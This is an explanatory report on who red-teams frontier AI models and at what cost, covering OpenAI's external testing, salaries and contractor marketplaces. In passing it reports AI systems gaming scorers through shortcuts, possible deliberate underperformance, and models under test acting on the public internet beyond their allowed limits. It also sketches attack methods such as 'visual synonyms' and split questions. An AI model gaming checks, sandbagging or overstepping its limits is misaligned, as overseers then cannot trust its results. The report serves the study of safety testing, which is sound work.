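# Who Tests Frontier AI Models, and What It Costs: The Labor Market for Expert Red-Teaming

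## What expert red-teaming is, who does it and what it costs to run

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses before others do. The term comes from American military war games, in which "red teams" played the enemy against "blue teams". Computer security adopted it for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a network. AI companies then borrowed it from computer security, and its meaning became looser, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Many people use it to mean prompting a chatbot until it produces something its maker has forbidden, while others use it for almost any test of what a model can do.

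Expert red-teaming is the part of this work that requires specialist knowledge. Anyone can tell that a chatbot has sworn at a customer, but it takes a virologist to tell whether its advice on growing a virus would work in a laboratory. Much of the demand comes from companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveys outside checks on AI developers and proposes stronger ones. It reports that when these companies show outsiders something the public cannot see, the questions mostly concern biological, chemical, nuclear and computer-security dangers and models that deceive.

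### How it differs from other tests

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus.

The company would probably begin with a capability evaluation, a test of how well a model performs a given kind of task. It would ask the model a few hundred questions about laboratory virology and count the good answers. A second model often does the marking, so the test is quick to repeat. But *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that automation pulls testers towards questions a machine can score and away from what they wanted to know. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member network of government testing bodies.

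In expert red-teaming, a virologist might spend several days with a model, posing as a student, breaking a forbidden question into innocent-looking pieces and noting what the model answers. A dangerous answer reveals a weakness, but if the virologist gets none, the company knows only that this person did not find a weakness in that time. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a model has flaws but not that it has none.

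An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance on a task. The company gives some volunteers the model and others an ordinary search engine, sets them all the same task and compares the results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes such a study, run at Amazon on a model before its release (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Volunteers with little or no scientific training planned simulated attacks. Some had only internet search, some had the model from the start, and some planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. Expert-quality instructions appeared across the fields, but the study confirmed a material improvement in the plans only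 for radiological weapons. A red team working alone would have found those instructions but could not have determined how much they added to what a search engine provides.

An audit checks whether a company's claims are true. If the company says its safeguards stop the model from helping with viruses, an outside auditor checks that claim against test logs, internal documents and interviews with staff. The auditor may also commission a red team as part of the audit. Brundage and colleagues wrote that full auditing of frontier developers, which in their sense includes deep access to confidential information, did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

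Practitioners use these terms inconsistently. RAND, an American research institute, has used *uplift* for any gain in human performance from AI, while the British government's testers have used it for help to people who mean harm. OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and another, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). A job advertisement or budget line headed "red-teaming" may likewise cover any of the work above, so prices are hard to compare.

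### One test from start to finish

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer organises this work. The virologist's test would go roughly as follows.

The developer's own staff usually make the first choice of question, since they have seen the early results and know where the model has improved. A usable question specifies the harm, the victim and the culprit, so "a novice with a home laboratory" is better than "biology". Careful testers do as much as they can before the model arrives. The UK government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, described its earlier practice in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its staff wrote the methods, and even a draft of the report, in advance.

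The developer next has to find people whose knowledge fits the question and whom it can trust with the answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, expects outside assessors to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any. An uplift study also has to screen out volunteers who know too much, because they would spoil it. For the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology and excluded anyone who had completed a biology degree.

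The testers then sign confidentiality terms. For an outside organisation, these are usually part of a privately negotiated contract that also sets the scope of the test, the evaluator's access and what it may publish. UK AISI also gave each main company and each pre-release exercise its own code name, and limited information to named lists of staff.

Testers may work with a version of the model without safeguards or with the finished product. The version without safeguards shows what the model knows, but the findings may be out of date once the developer has changed it. The finished product is what the public would use, but people may already be using it by the time it is tested. The time testers have with the model matters as much as the version. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with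 each of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI estimated that its most intensive tier of testing, with full expert red-teaming, could take several weeks.

The virologist then probes the model, either by following the fixed steps of a scenario or by starting from a broad goal and seeing how much the model will help with it. The notes record each prompt and answer, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reason for the rating. The developer's staff assess this material against company policy, and sometimes find that no policy covers it. The results go into a report, and the developer decides whether to strengthen the safeguards, hold the model back or release it. Testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, got past its block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI used their findings to strengthen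 the block before release.

### Who does the testing

In-house red-teamers are employees of the developer. They can start before a model is ready to show outsiders and can work on material the company will not share for legal or commercial reasons, but their employer wants to release the model.

A developer brings in individual specialists, such as biologists, chemists and lawyers, for one campaign because it lacks their knowledge. OpenAI, for instance, had scientists help judge how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Larger numbers of hourly contractors do more routine work, writing attack prompts and scoring answers. Many find the work through online marketplaces such as Mercor.

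Security firms sell testing as a service. Some come from penetration testing, the older trade of breaking into clients' systems with their permission. Newer ones such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs focus on AI models' safeguards. Developers can also reach independent hackers directly through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report.

Nonprofit evaluators include METR, which tests how much models can do without human help, and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks. They are small. Brundage and colleagues put METR at between 21 and 50 staff in January 2026. Government institutes, chiefly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can use national-security information in their work. The same survey estimated that nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of frontier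 models.

Developers use a mix of these suppliers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety framework, which lists vendors, in-house experts, specialised firms and academics together. Some outside experts fill a gap in the developer's own team rather than check its work. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "supplementation" and distinguishes it from work in which outsiders verify the developer's results or test its claims with their own methods.

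### What the money buys

The costs fall under six headings. Each includes some expenses that an organisation pays once or at long intervals, and others that it pays again for every model.

| Cost | Mostly paid once | Comes back with each model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | Training testers in the method | Days of probing and of reading transcripts |
| Recruitment and vetting | Building a roster of trusted people | Finding people for new fields; fresh volunteers for an uplift study |
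| Secure access | Protected computers and handling rules | Contract terms, accounts and technical help |
| Test tasks | Writing questions, scenarios and simulated targets | Replacing tasks that have become too easy or have leaked into training data |
| Computing | Software for running tests and storing logs | Every question, attempt and repeat run |
| Grading and reporting | Scoring guides; checking an automatic grader against experts | Scoring new answers, quality checks, the report |

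Expert time is the hardest of these to reduce. UK AISI found that red-teaming took so much human effort that it covered fewer subjects than automated tests and usually tried each scenario only once. Expert time is even harder to reduce in laboratory uplift studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that somebody has to watch the participants while they work, to collect data and to keep them safe.

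The main way to save money is to turn an expert's work into a test that runs without the expert. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts written by red-teamers, had GPT-4 generate many more like them, and used an automatic classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request. This turned an expense that would have recurred with the next model into a largely one-time cost. However, automatic graders still need checking against human judgement. Ahmad and colleagues also expect that as models improve, people will need more knowledge to judge the answers and more effort to break the safeguards. Each new test will therefore probably cost more to develop than the last.

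Computing costs depend on testers' choices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises several attempts at each question, because a model's answers vary, and notes that letting a model reason for longer generally improves its score and raises the cost. It suggests a small trial run first. Brundage and colleagues list causes of wasted spending such as interfaces that fail hours into a test, severe limits on how fast evaluators can send requests, and developers who invalidate earlier results by updating a model midway.

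Other costs don't appear in an evaluator's budget. A longer testing window requires more oversight from the developer's staff and may delay the release. Testers who spend their days thinking like attackers and reading harmful material may need mental-health support, which Ahmad and colleagues say organisers should provide.

### Four ways of paying

A salaried red-teamer can spend a month on a line of attack that leads nowhere and still draw full pay. But Brundage and colleagues describe safety teams under pressure from their employers to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time.

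Contractors paid by the hour earn the same rate whatever they find, so they have no reason to exaggerate a finding, but also little reason to pursue a difficult one beyond the hours the client has approved. The client has a reason to keep tasks short and closely specified, which suits scoring answers better than open-ended exploration.

In a bug bounty, the developer pays only for flaws that people find, so searchers bear the cost of unsuccessful searches. A bounty can attract many searchers at little fixed cost, and the developer can pay more for more serious flaws. It also favours flaws that a person can find and prove quickly. Someone who searches carefully for three weeks and finds nothing is not paid, although that result is valuable to a company about to release a model.

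An evaluator funded by donations or public money does not need the developer's fee, but it still depends on the developer, which in most cases decides who gets early access. Funders also have their own priorities, and a grant or government budget can shrink for reasons unrelated to the quality of the testing. Assessment organisations generally rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI companies, and those payments create a risk that the client gets a lenient report. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, industry levies and funds controlled by a regulator as other possible payers, but recommend none of them yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

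### Public evidence on pay and cost

Outsiders can learn about prices mostly from job advertisements, the published terms of companies and bounty schemes, and a handful of disclosures. An advertisement gives the pay range an employer offers, but not what the successful candidate accepted or how many hours of work a contractor got. Bounty terms include the rules and often the top prize, but they leave out the unpaid hours worked by people who didn't win it.

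Disclosed budgets are not detailed enough to show what a single test costs. UK AISI reports £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff. That is up to £660,000 per technical staff member, but the money also covers computing, research and other staff, so the figure can't be used to estimate a tester's pay or the cost of testing one model.

The contracts that would show who does expert red-teaming and what it costs are almost always confidential. Some developers do not even name their testers. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside testing without saying who did it, and Brundage and colleagues could not tell whether those testers were free to discuss the work. Ahmad and colleagues call their form of red-teaming "resource intensive" in both time and money, and the Frontier Model Forum writes of "real costs" for repeating a developer's tests, but neither gives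 a figure. The available figures therefore come mostly from employers that recruit in public, bounty schemes that publish their terms, and nonprofits and government bodies that report on themselves. Figures are scarcest for one-off contracts between a developer and a small firm or a single expert.

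## How OpenAI divides testing between employees and outside specialists

OpenAI employs its own red-teamers and also pays outsiders to test its models. It has described how it runs an outside red-teaming campaign, published excerpts from its contracts and advertised salaries for in-house testers. These documents don't include the fees it pays outsiders, but together they show how it divides the work between them and its employees.

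### From single campaigns to a standing network

OpenAI brought in outside experts to test DALL-E 2 in early 2022, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). It did the same for GPT-4, selecting testers separately before each major launch. In 2023 it opened the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, a roster of specialists it could call on at any stage of a model's development.

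OpenAI listed 26 fields of interest, from chemistry and cybersecurity to child safety and linguistics. Applicants needed proven, relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, but not experience with AI. Members signed a non-disclosure agreement for each project, and some of the work could stay confidential indefinitely. They could still publish their own research and take other jobs. OpenAI paid them only for time spent on projects and warned that it would not call on every member for every model.

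Outside specialists could commit as little as 5 to 10 hours a year. A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours, so 200 specialists giving ten hours each would add about as much time as one new employee. The roster mainly gave OpenAI a wider range of expertise. In five hours, a linguist can notice a problem that no engineer would recognise, but can hardly learn how a new model behaves well enough to break strong safeguards.

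The rule against conflicts of interest is also hard to apply to people chosen for their standing in a field. In their white paper on OpenAI's outside red-teaming, Ahmad and colleagues warn that testers often have research or business interests, and that early access to a model may give them an unfair advantage. OpenAI closed applications on 1 December 2023 and said it might reopen them.

### How a campaign runs

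The white paper divides a campaign into four steps: choosing the testers, choosing the model version, preparing the testers' tools and instructions, and turning the results into evaluations.

OpenAI chooses testers based on what the new model can do. For GPT-4, it prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would act on its own or seek power. DALL-E 3 produced images, so misleading pictures and biased portrayals mattered more. The o1 campaign in 2024 covered resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), the planning of real-world attacks, natural sciences and AI research itself. OpenAI also considers testers' languages, countries, ages and education. If its staff trust an existing benchmark for a field, they may use that and assign the experts to other areas.

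The version of the model that testers receive also affects what they can learn. A snapshot taken before any safety work may be awkward to use and less helpful than the finished model, so testers can underestimate what the finished model will do. Preparing that snapshot may also take separate engineering work. A later version with some safeguards lets testers check whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Even a version with all its planned safeguards may lack the monitoring and account bans that protect the public product.

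OpenAI's instructions to testers range from open-ended exploration to a fixed list of subjects and attackers. They may describe the model's known strengths, its safeguards and the most important risks. Testers then use one of several interfaces. API access suits people who can write scripts to send many requests. The ordinary product shows testers what a user would see, and a specialised platform can display several answers side by side with questions for the tester to fill in. The interface affects who can take part, because experts in subjects such as chemistry may not know how to program.

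As the last part of the preparation, OpenAI usually prescribes a report format so that its staff can add the best attacks to existing tests. This works well for a single prompt and answer but less well when a model holds a long conversation or operates other software, and Ahmad and colleagues expect the format will have to change.

Some of the most useful findings are things testers weren't asked to look for. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being told to. OpenAI built safeguards against this and a test to detect it. Testers of GPT-4 noticed that it could encode and decode text, which led staff to study whether one model could pass hidden text to another.

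### Three forms of outside work

By late 2025 OpenAI was paying outsiders for other work as well as red-teaming. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside assessment.

In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation applies its own methods to an early version of a model. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI commissioned such evaluations of long autonomous tasks, deception, the planning of laboratory experiments, offensive hacking and other subjects. Evaluators of biological and computer-security risks tested the model with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer. This access can reveal deliberate underperformance that might not be visible in the answers alone.

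In a methodology review, OpenAI runs the experiments and outside specialists assess them. When the company prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its staff trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and computer security, to learn what a malicious user might achieve with the same method. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment and skill for this, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with outside reviewers over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It changed the final training process in response and published its reasons for rejecting some suggestions. A review costs far less than repeating the work, but the reviewers depend on the developer's experiments, so they can point out a missing test but can't learn what its results would have been.

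In the third form, probing by subject-matter experts, specialists from outside AI judge a model in their own field. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks, biologists tested scenarios they had invented on a "helpful-only" model, which also answers harmful requests. They scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. In this context, OpenAI uses "red-teaming" only for attempts to break particular safeguards, not for this kind of probing. The scores are weaker evidence than an uplift study because the experts have to imagine what a novice could do.

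### Payment and permission to publish

OpenAI offers payment for all three forms, in cash, API credits (prepaid use of its models) or both. Credits cover the cost of running the model but not specialists' time. Some assessors decline payment on principle. Payment doesn't depend on the result, so evaluators don't lose a fee by reporting problems, but OpenAI still chooses whom to invite next time.

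Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications. It says it does this to protect confidential information and check facts, but the contract excerpts it released give it more control than those purposes require. Under them, the assessor's own work product, anything an unreleased model produces and the terms of the contract are all confidential, which helps explain why prices are so hard to find. An assessor may use the work for research or academic publication, but not commercially, and needs OpenAI's written approval first. The excerpts contain no deadline for that approval and no grounds on which OpenAI must grant it.

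Launching the product only partly lifts these limits. One excerpt treats any version or snapshot as unreleased if the public does not have it on the proposed publication date. Since a helpful-only model is not meant for the public, findings from it would remain under OpenAI's control after the ordinary model launched. Another excerpt is less restrictive, ending confidentiality after two years except for trade secrets and letting researchers use results from the public version in noncommercial work.

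OpenAI has approved substantial reports under such terms, including METR's on GPT-5 and one on o1 by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI has refused to approve or asked evaluators to change. The terms also predate its November 2026 agreements to place evaluators inside the company. In between, two outside testers reported that models under evaluation had acted on the public internet beyond the test's intended limits. OpenAI (2026) responded in August that it would review how it agrees on the scope of risky tests, grants access with weaker safeguards and sets rules for isolating the models.

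### What OpenAI wants from an evaluation

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) addresses the quality of the tests. It focuses mainly on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. A model that fails a long task in a simple harness may finish it in a better one.

OpenAI wants evaluators to state what they are trying to establish. Those measuring how much a model can do should use the strongest setup that a capable user would plausibly have. Those comparing two models should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and those testing safeguards should imitate a particular attacker, with that attacker's tools and money. OpenAI asks people who test its own models' capabilities to run the models at least once through Codex, its coding agent, so that nobody relies solely on calling the model directly.

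The playbook also lists reasons to distrust a score. The model may have seen the answers in training, refused the task or found a shortcut that satisfies the automatic scorer, and some tasks are broken. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

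These requirements are sensible, but they make testing more expensive. OpenAI wants evaluators to check samples for such problems in every assessment, which takes skilled reviewers time. It also wants them to report the computing budget and say whether a larger one would have raised the score. In one set of UK AISI hacking tests, a tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget tried.

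Most of this advice would make a model look more dangerous, since stronger setups bring out more ability. That reduces the concern that a developer writing the rules for its own examiners will favour itself. The advice could still favour the developer where it warns that testers may exaggerate the risk if they give an attacker too large a budget. The warning is correct, but it leaves room for argument over what budget is realistic.

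### The jobs inside

OpenAI advertises several kinds of testing job. It wants its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* to have at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The specialist designs biological test scenarios, judges the resulting reports and finds outside experts. The job also includes running the company's biology bounty, whose main reward OpenAI doubled to $50,000 in 2026.

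OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* job in computer security requires deep experience in either hacking or evaluating AI models, and a working knowledge of the other. The specialist must write code and judge whether an apparent danger would give a real attacker anything new. The *Researcher, Automated Red Teaming* builds systems that continuously search for attacks on OpenAI's safeguards. That job requires research and software engineering skills, but not a biology degree or a security career.

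Buying tests from outsiders also creates work for employees. OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, Trustworthy AI* looks for outside evaluators and manages their assessments of major launches. Its *Research Program Manager* for "adversarial model research" designs and runs red-teaming campaigns and gets the findings into model training.

Other developers recruit from the same pool. Anthropic advertises a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* role for people with deep security expertise who can build and test autonomous hacking systems. Applicants for its *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) role need experience jailbreaking models and a public record, such as disclosed software flaws. Google DeepMind's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026) attacks AI agents while colleagues are still designing them, and must have five years' experience in red-teaming,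 offensive security or attacks on machine-learning systems. Microsoft's *Security Researcher* works in short bursts on products and models before launch.

| Employer and job | Advertised annual pay in the US | Main background |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biosafety red-teaming | $158,400–$320,000 plus equity | Biological and related weapons risks |
| OpenAI, cyber red-teaming | $198,000–$320,000 plus equity | Security or model evaluation |
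| OpenAI, adversarial research programme | $239,000–$328,000 plus equity | Technical programme management |
| OpenAI, outside assessments | $270,000–$340,000 plus equity | Research partnerships, programme management |
| OpenAI, automated red-teaming | $295,000–$445,000 | Machine-learning research and software |
| Anthropic, safeguards red team | $320,000–$405,000 | Penetration testing and jailbreaking |
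| Anthropic, frontier red team (cyber) | $320,000–$850,000 | Security research and AI agents |
| Google DeepMind, agentic red team | $174,000–$253,000 plus 15% target bonus and equity | Offensive security, attacks on AI models |
| Microsoft, AI red team | $102,100–$202,200; up to $219,200 in San Francisco and New York | Security and testing AI agents |

The bottom of both Anthropic pay ranges equals the top of OpenAI's ranges for biology and computer security. The advertisements are not fully comparable, because they cover different levels of seniority, and shares in a fast-growing company may be worth more than the salary. Microsoft's range is base pay, and its advertisement is undated. Within OpenAI, the job that requires eight years of specialist experience has the lowest starting figure, about $137,000 below the automated red-teaming researcher's. One likely reason is competition, since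 people who can build AI research systems can get offers from other AI developers, while most other employers of biologists pay less. OpenAI also offers the biology job remotely across the United States, which may lower the bottom of the range.

### What each group can do

Employees can help fix the weaknesses they find. According to the automated red-teaming job advertisement, OpenAI expects the researcher to pass successful attacks to the team that builds its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. That team trains the classifiers on those attacks, and the researcher can then attack the improved version. An outsider on a short contract may never see that version. Employees can also run experiments too large to hand to outsiders, as they did with gpt-oss.

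They can also automate some of the attacking. In research accompanying its white paper, OpenAI trained one model to trick another into giving forbidden advice. It rewarded the attacking model for succeeding and for using an approach unlike its earlier ones. Previous systems tended to repeat a known trick or produce original attacks that failed. This automation makes many more attempts possible, but a person still has to decide which harms to look for.

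Outside specialists supply knowledge that a developer rarely needs full-time. Hiring one employee for each of the 26 fields in OpenAI's network would cost about $4.1 million a year before equity and benefits, based on the lowest salary in its job advertisements. OpenAI could afford that, but an expert in a field such as biometrics might have little to do between testing campaigns, and their advice would become less valuable as they lost touch with the field.

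The other advantage is credibility. Ahmad and colleagues argue that independent experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, and an outside organisation can bring a method that the developer did not choose. For the public, this advantage depends on what the outsider is allowed to disclose. A specialist who reports privately can still improve the model, but the public sees only the developer's summary of that advice in the system card, the document published with the model.

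### The standing of red teams

Good testers can accomplish little if managers ignore them. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. They recruited through professional and social networks, then asked interviewees to suggest others. Five participants were university researchers, and most of the rest worked for technology companies. More than half of the 17 had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Teams usually had ten or fewer members.

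They found that red teams had low standing inside organisations. Testing often started after developers had built the product, so a serious finding meant expensive changes and a late launch. One tester described a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Companies often gave the work to students, recent graduates and women with little authority, and most offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days with violent or sexual material. Employees who knew how colleagues had trained a model could also end up looking for flaws only where the defenders expected them.

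In the most extreme example, a government project had six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers defending the system. This account comes from one interviewee, so it doesn't show the usual ratio, and defenders may reasonably need more people if they must also repair the system. In another case, the whole red team was four part-time interns.

Seventeen interviews can show how such pressure works, but not how common it is. The sample was young and local, and people who recommend one another may share the same complaints. Some of the work involved checking whether a chatbot would repeat terms from official lists of sensitive words, which is very different from testing a frontier model for help with a virus. OpenAI's advertised jobs are clearly better paid and more senior than the interns' jobs, but pay is a poor guide to influence. In its biology and computer-security advertisements,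 OpenAI asks for risk assessments and recommendations but mentions no power to delay a release.

Two of the clearest accounts of pressure came from people at outsourcing firms. One told Ren and colleagues that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. The other was on a team that broke into a weather-forecasting system and discovered a way to pause the sensors. Furious leaders ordered the team to stop, and the defenders could not fix the flaw. OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on results would protect an outside tester's fee in such a case, but it would not keep the test going.

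## Hourly contractors hired through Mercor and similar marketplaces

A developer that wants several hundred people to attack a model or score the results can hire them by the hour through an online marketplace. The best documented is Mercor, a San Francisco company that three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology firms. AI developers then began asking it for professionals who could produce training data. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts its gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Handshake, originally a job site for college graduates, earns nearly $1 billion a year from similar work at its current rate, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors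 to Train AI*.

Most people on these platforms write and grade training examples rather than attack models. Mercor hires red-teamers on the same contract terms, so other contractors' experiences are useful evidence about red-teaming jobs. Red-teamers with rare skills may get better treatment, though.

### From the order to the finished task

The developer decides what work it wants done and by what kind of expert. The marketplace then advertises the job or invites people who have already signed up. According to *Mercor*, in the newsletter selinasstack, Mercor gives its clients dashboards for choosing experts by field and past performance and for tracking a project's progress.

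When Mercor closed one listing for AI red-teamers, it sent applicants to a standing pool, listed as *Data Analysis Expert*. Joining takes about 20 minutes, during which applicants submit a résumé and answer questions from an AI interviewer. Mercor verifies their background and may invite them to a project "within a week or several months", but it doesn't formally accept or reject anyone through the listing. The company claims more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. About 30,000 contractors, less than 1% of that number, were active each week in May 2026.

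A short interview can show that someone knows virology, but it is a poor test of whether they can break a model's safeguards. Some smaller recruiters test that skill directly. Trajectory Labs, which hires red-teamers to test unreleased products, gave applicants a practical challenge before a 30-minute interview.

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. One of them, a former journalist he calls Katya, had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software before starting with Mercor. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". On her second project, they announced new tasks in a group chat, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. Other contractors then reviewed the finished work.

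The software records working time to the second, and Mercor can deduct minutes that it classes as unproductive. Companies told Dzieza that they need the software to count hours accurately and to catch people who break their ban on using AI. It also pressures people to finish quickly. One contractor switched the timer off while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid when a task ran over its target time, because he had seen slower colleagues disappear from the project.

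Such pressure is especially damaging in red-teaming, where a good attack may take an afternoon of conversation. A retail expert on another project had the similar job of writing requests that a model could not handle. Managers cut her target from eight hours a task to five and then to three and a half. She began asking ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to defeat them, so some of the ideas the client was paying an expert for came from chatbots. She then used another chatbot to make the result sound human.

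### What the marketplace keeps

Mercor bills the client, pays the contractor and keeps the difference. According to Contrary Research, its first client paid $500 a week for a software developer, and Mercor kept roughly 30% of that. In more recent estimates, Sacra, which analyses private companies, puts Mercor's share at 30–40% of gross revenue, and selinasstack puts it at about 35%.

Mercor's own figures are consistent with these. In *When you go from $2 million a month* (2026), its engineers Jacob Brazeal and Derek Shimozawa wrote that the company paid contractors over $2 million a day. At that rate, payouts for the first half of 2026 would total about $362 million, or 59% of gross revenue. The calculation is rough because the daily figure is a minimum and the company was growing quickly.

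Mercor's share also has to cover its costs. According to TrustList, the company says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries. It also has to recruit people and manage projects, and some of that management was basic. Brazeal and Shimozawa describe project leads who recorded completed tasks in a spreadsheet and issued bonuses by hand, so some contractors got the wrong bonus or none.

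### What testers are offered

Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer*, from July 2026, is the clearest example of this kind of work and pays $70 to $84 an hour. Testers write prompts meant to produce unsafe behaviour, record the weaknesses they find and help write reports. OpenTrain AI's *AI Red Teaming and Prompt-Injection Security Expert* (2026) is more technical. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in something a model reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. *Geophysics Expert*, a Mercor job listed on AITraining.jobs, is for a scientist who designs tests of AI models but does not attack them.

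| Posting | Date | Hourly pay | Skills | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, red-teamer | November 2025 | $50–$80 | Information security, software engineering, research | Remote, full-time for two months |
| OpenTrain AI, security red-teamer | 30 June 2026 | $50–$90 | Expert-level work in attacking or evaluating AI, with a record of finding flaws | Remote, at least 20 hours a week |
| Mercor, safety red-teamer | July 2026 | $70–$84 | Degree, five years in a relevant field, experience testing AI | Remote, flexible hours; project may end early |
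| AITraining.jobs, geophysicist for Mercor | Undated | $80–$90 | Geophysics for mineral exploration | Remote contract |

Mercor accepts degrees in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, journalism, psychology and public policy for the red-teaming job. The required five years of experience can be in life sciences or investigative reporting. The pay range is the same for all applicants, although a biologist who can recognise a dangerous laboratory protocol is much harder to replace than someone who can spot a misleading political claim. The posting is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would have to pay for the rarest biological expertise.

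Rates for other work on these platforms vary widely. One Mercor project paid $21 an hour for tagging Instagram videos, while EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reports on the top of the market in October 2026. The difference probably has more to do with the high fees lawyers can already charge elsewhere than with the difficulty of the AI work.

The recruitment terms also exclude some qualified people. Mercor can't support workers on H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers and scientists in the United States hold, or those on STEM OPT, a work permit for recent foreign graduates in science and technology.

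### From an hourly rate to a year's income

At $77 an hour, the middle of Mercor's range, 2,000 hours of work would pay $154,000. That is close to the bottom of OpenAI's advertised salary range for a biosafety red-teamer, before equity and benefits. But contractors can't count on 2,000 hours. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and managers cancelled it a few days later. A screenwriter who also spoke to Dzieza waited five weeks for a project that managers kept saying was about to start.

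Many contractors also do unpaid work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* investigated Outlier, a competing platform owned by the data company Scale AI. One British worker spent 36 hours on paid tasks and 12 on unpaid training over three months, which reduced his effective pay from $15 an hour to $11.25. The investigation also cites a 2022 study of platform workers in poorer countries, who were unpaid for about 34% of their working time.

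Suppose a red-teamer gets three ten-week projects in a year, with 25 paid hours a week at $77 an hour. She earns $57,750 for 750 paid hours. If a quarter of her working time is unpaid, as it was for the British worker, she works 1,000 hours in all and earns an average of $57.75 an hour. She also spends the other 22 weeks waiting for work, and must cover payroll taxes and health insurance that an employer would help to pay. If only one of the three projects goes ahead, her income falls to $19,250.

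These working patterns are invented, but Mercor's totals suggest that full-time work is unusual. Paying $2 million a day to 30,000 active contractors comes to about $467 each per week, or about six hours of work at $77 an hour. That average includes many lower-paid kinds of work, and some contractors want only a few hours on top of another job. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists such people among the workforce, along with laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

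Rates can also fall during a project. In November 2025 Mercor ended the Instagram project, which had about 5,000 workers, and invited them to do the same job under a new name for $16 an hour. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, Mercor said the new project offered "steadier task volumes" and higher limits on weekly hours. At $16 an hour, a worker would have needed about 31% more hours to earn as much as before.

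The developer pays more than the contractor receives. If Mercor keeps 30–40% on red-teaming, a tester earning $77 an hour costs the developer between $110 and $128. A hundred testers working 40 hours each would earn $308,000 in total and cost the developer $440,000 to $513,000. The developer must also run the model and have its own staff study the findings. Even so, the bill for these 4,000 hours is small enough that price alone is unlikely to stop a large developer from buying more, though it is harder to find testers skilled enough to be worth hiring.

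### Who decides what counts as harm

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that researchers should study red-teaming as a job as well as a method. All four work at Microsoft Research, but the essay draws on their earlier research and other published work, not inside information about Microsoft. They mainly compare red-teaming to content moderation, the work of removing violent, sexual or abusive posts from social media.

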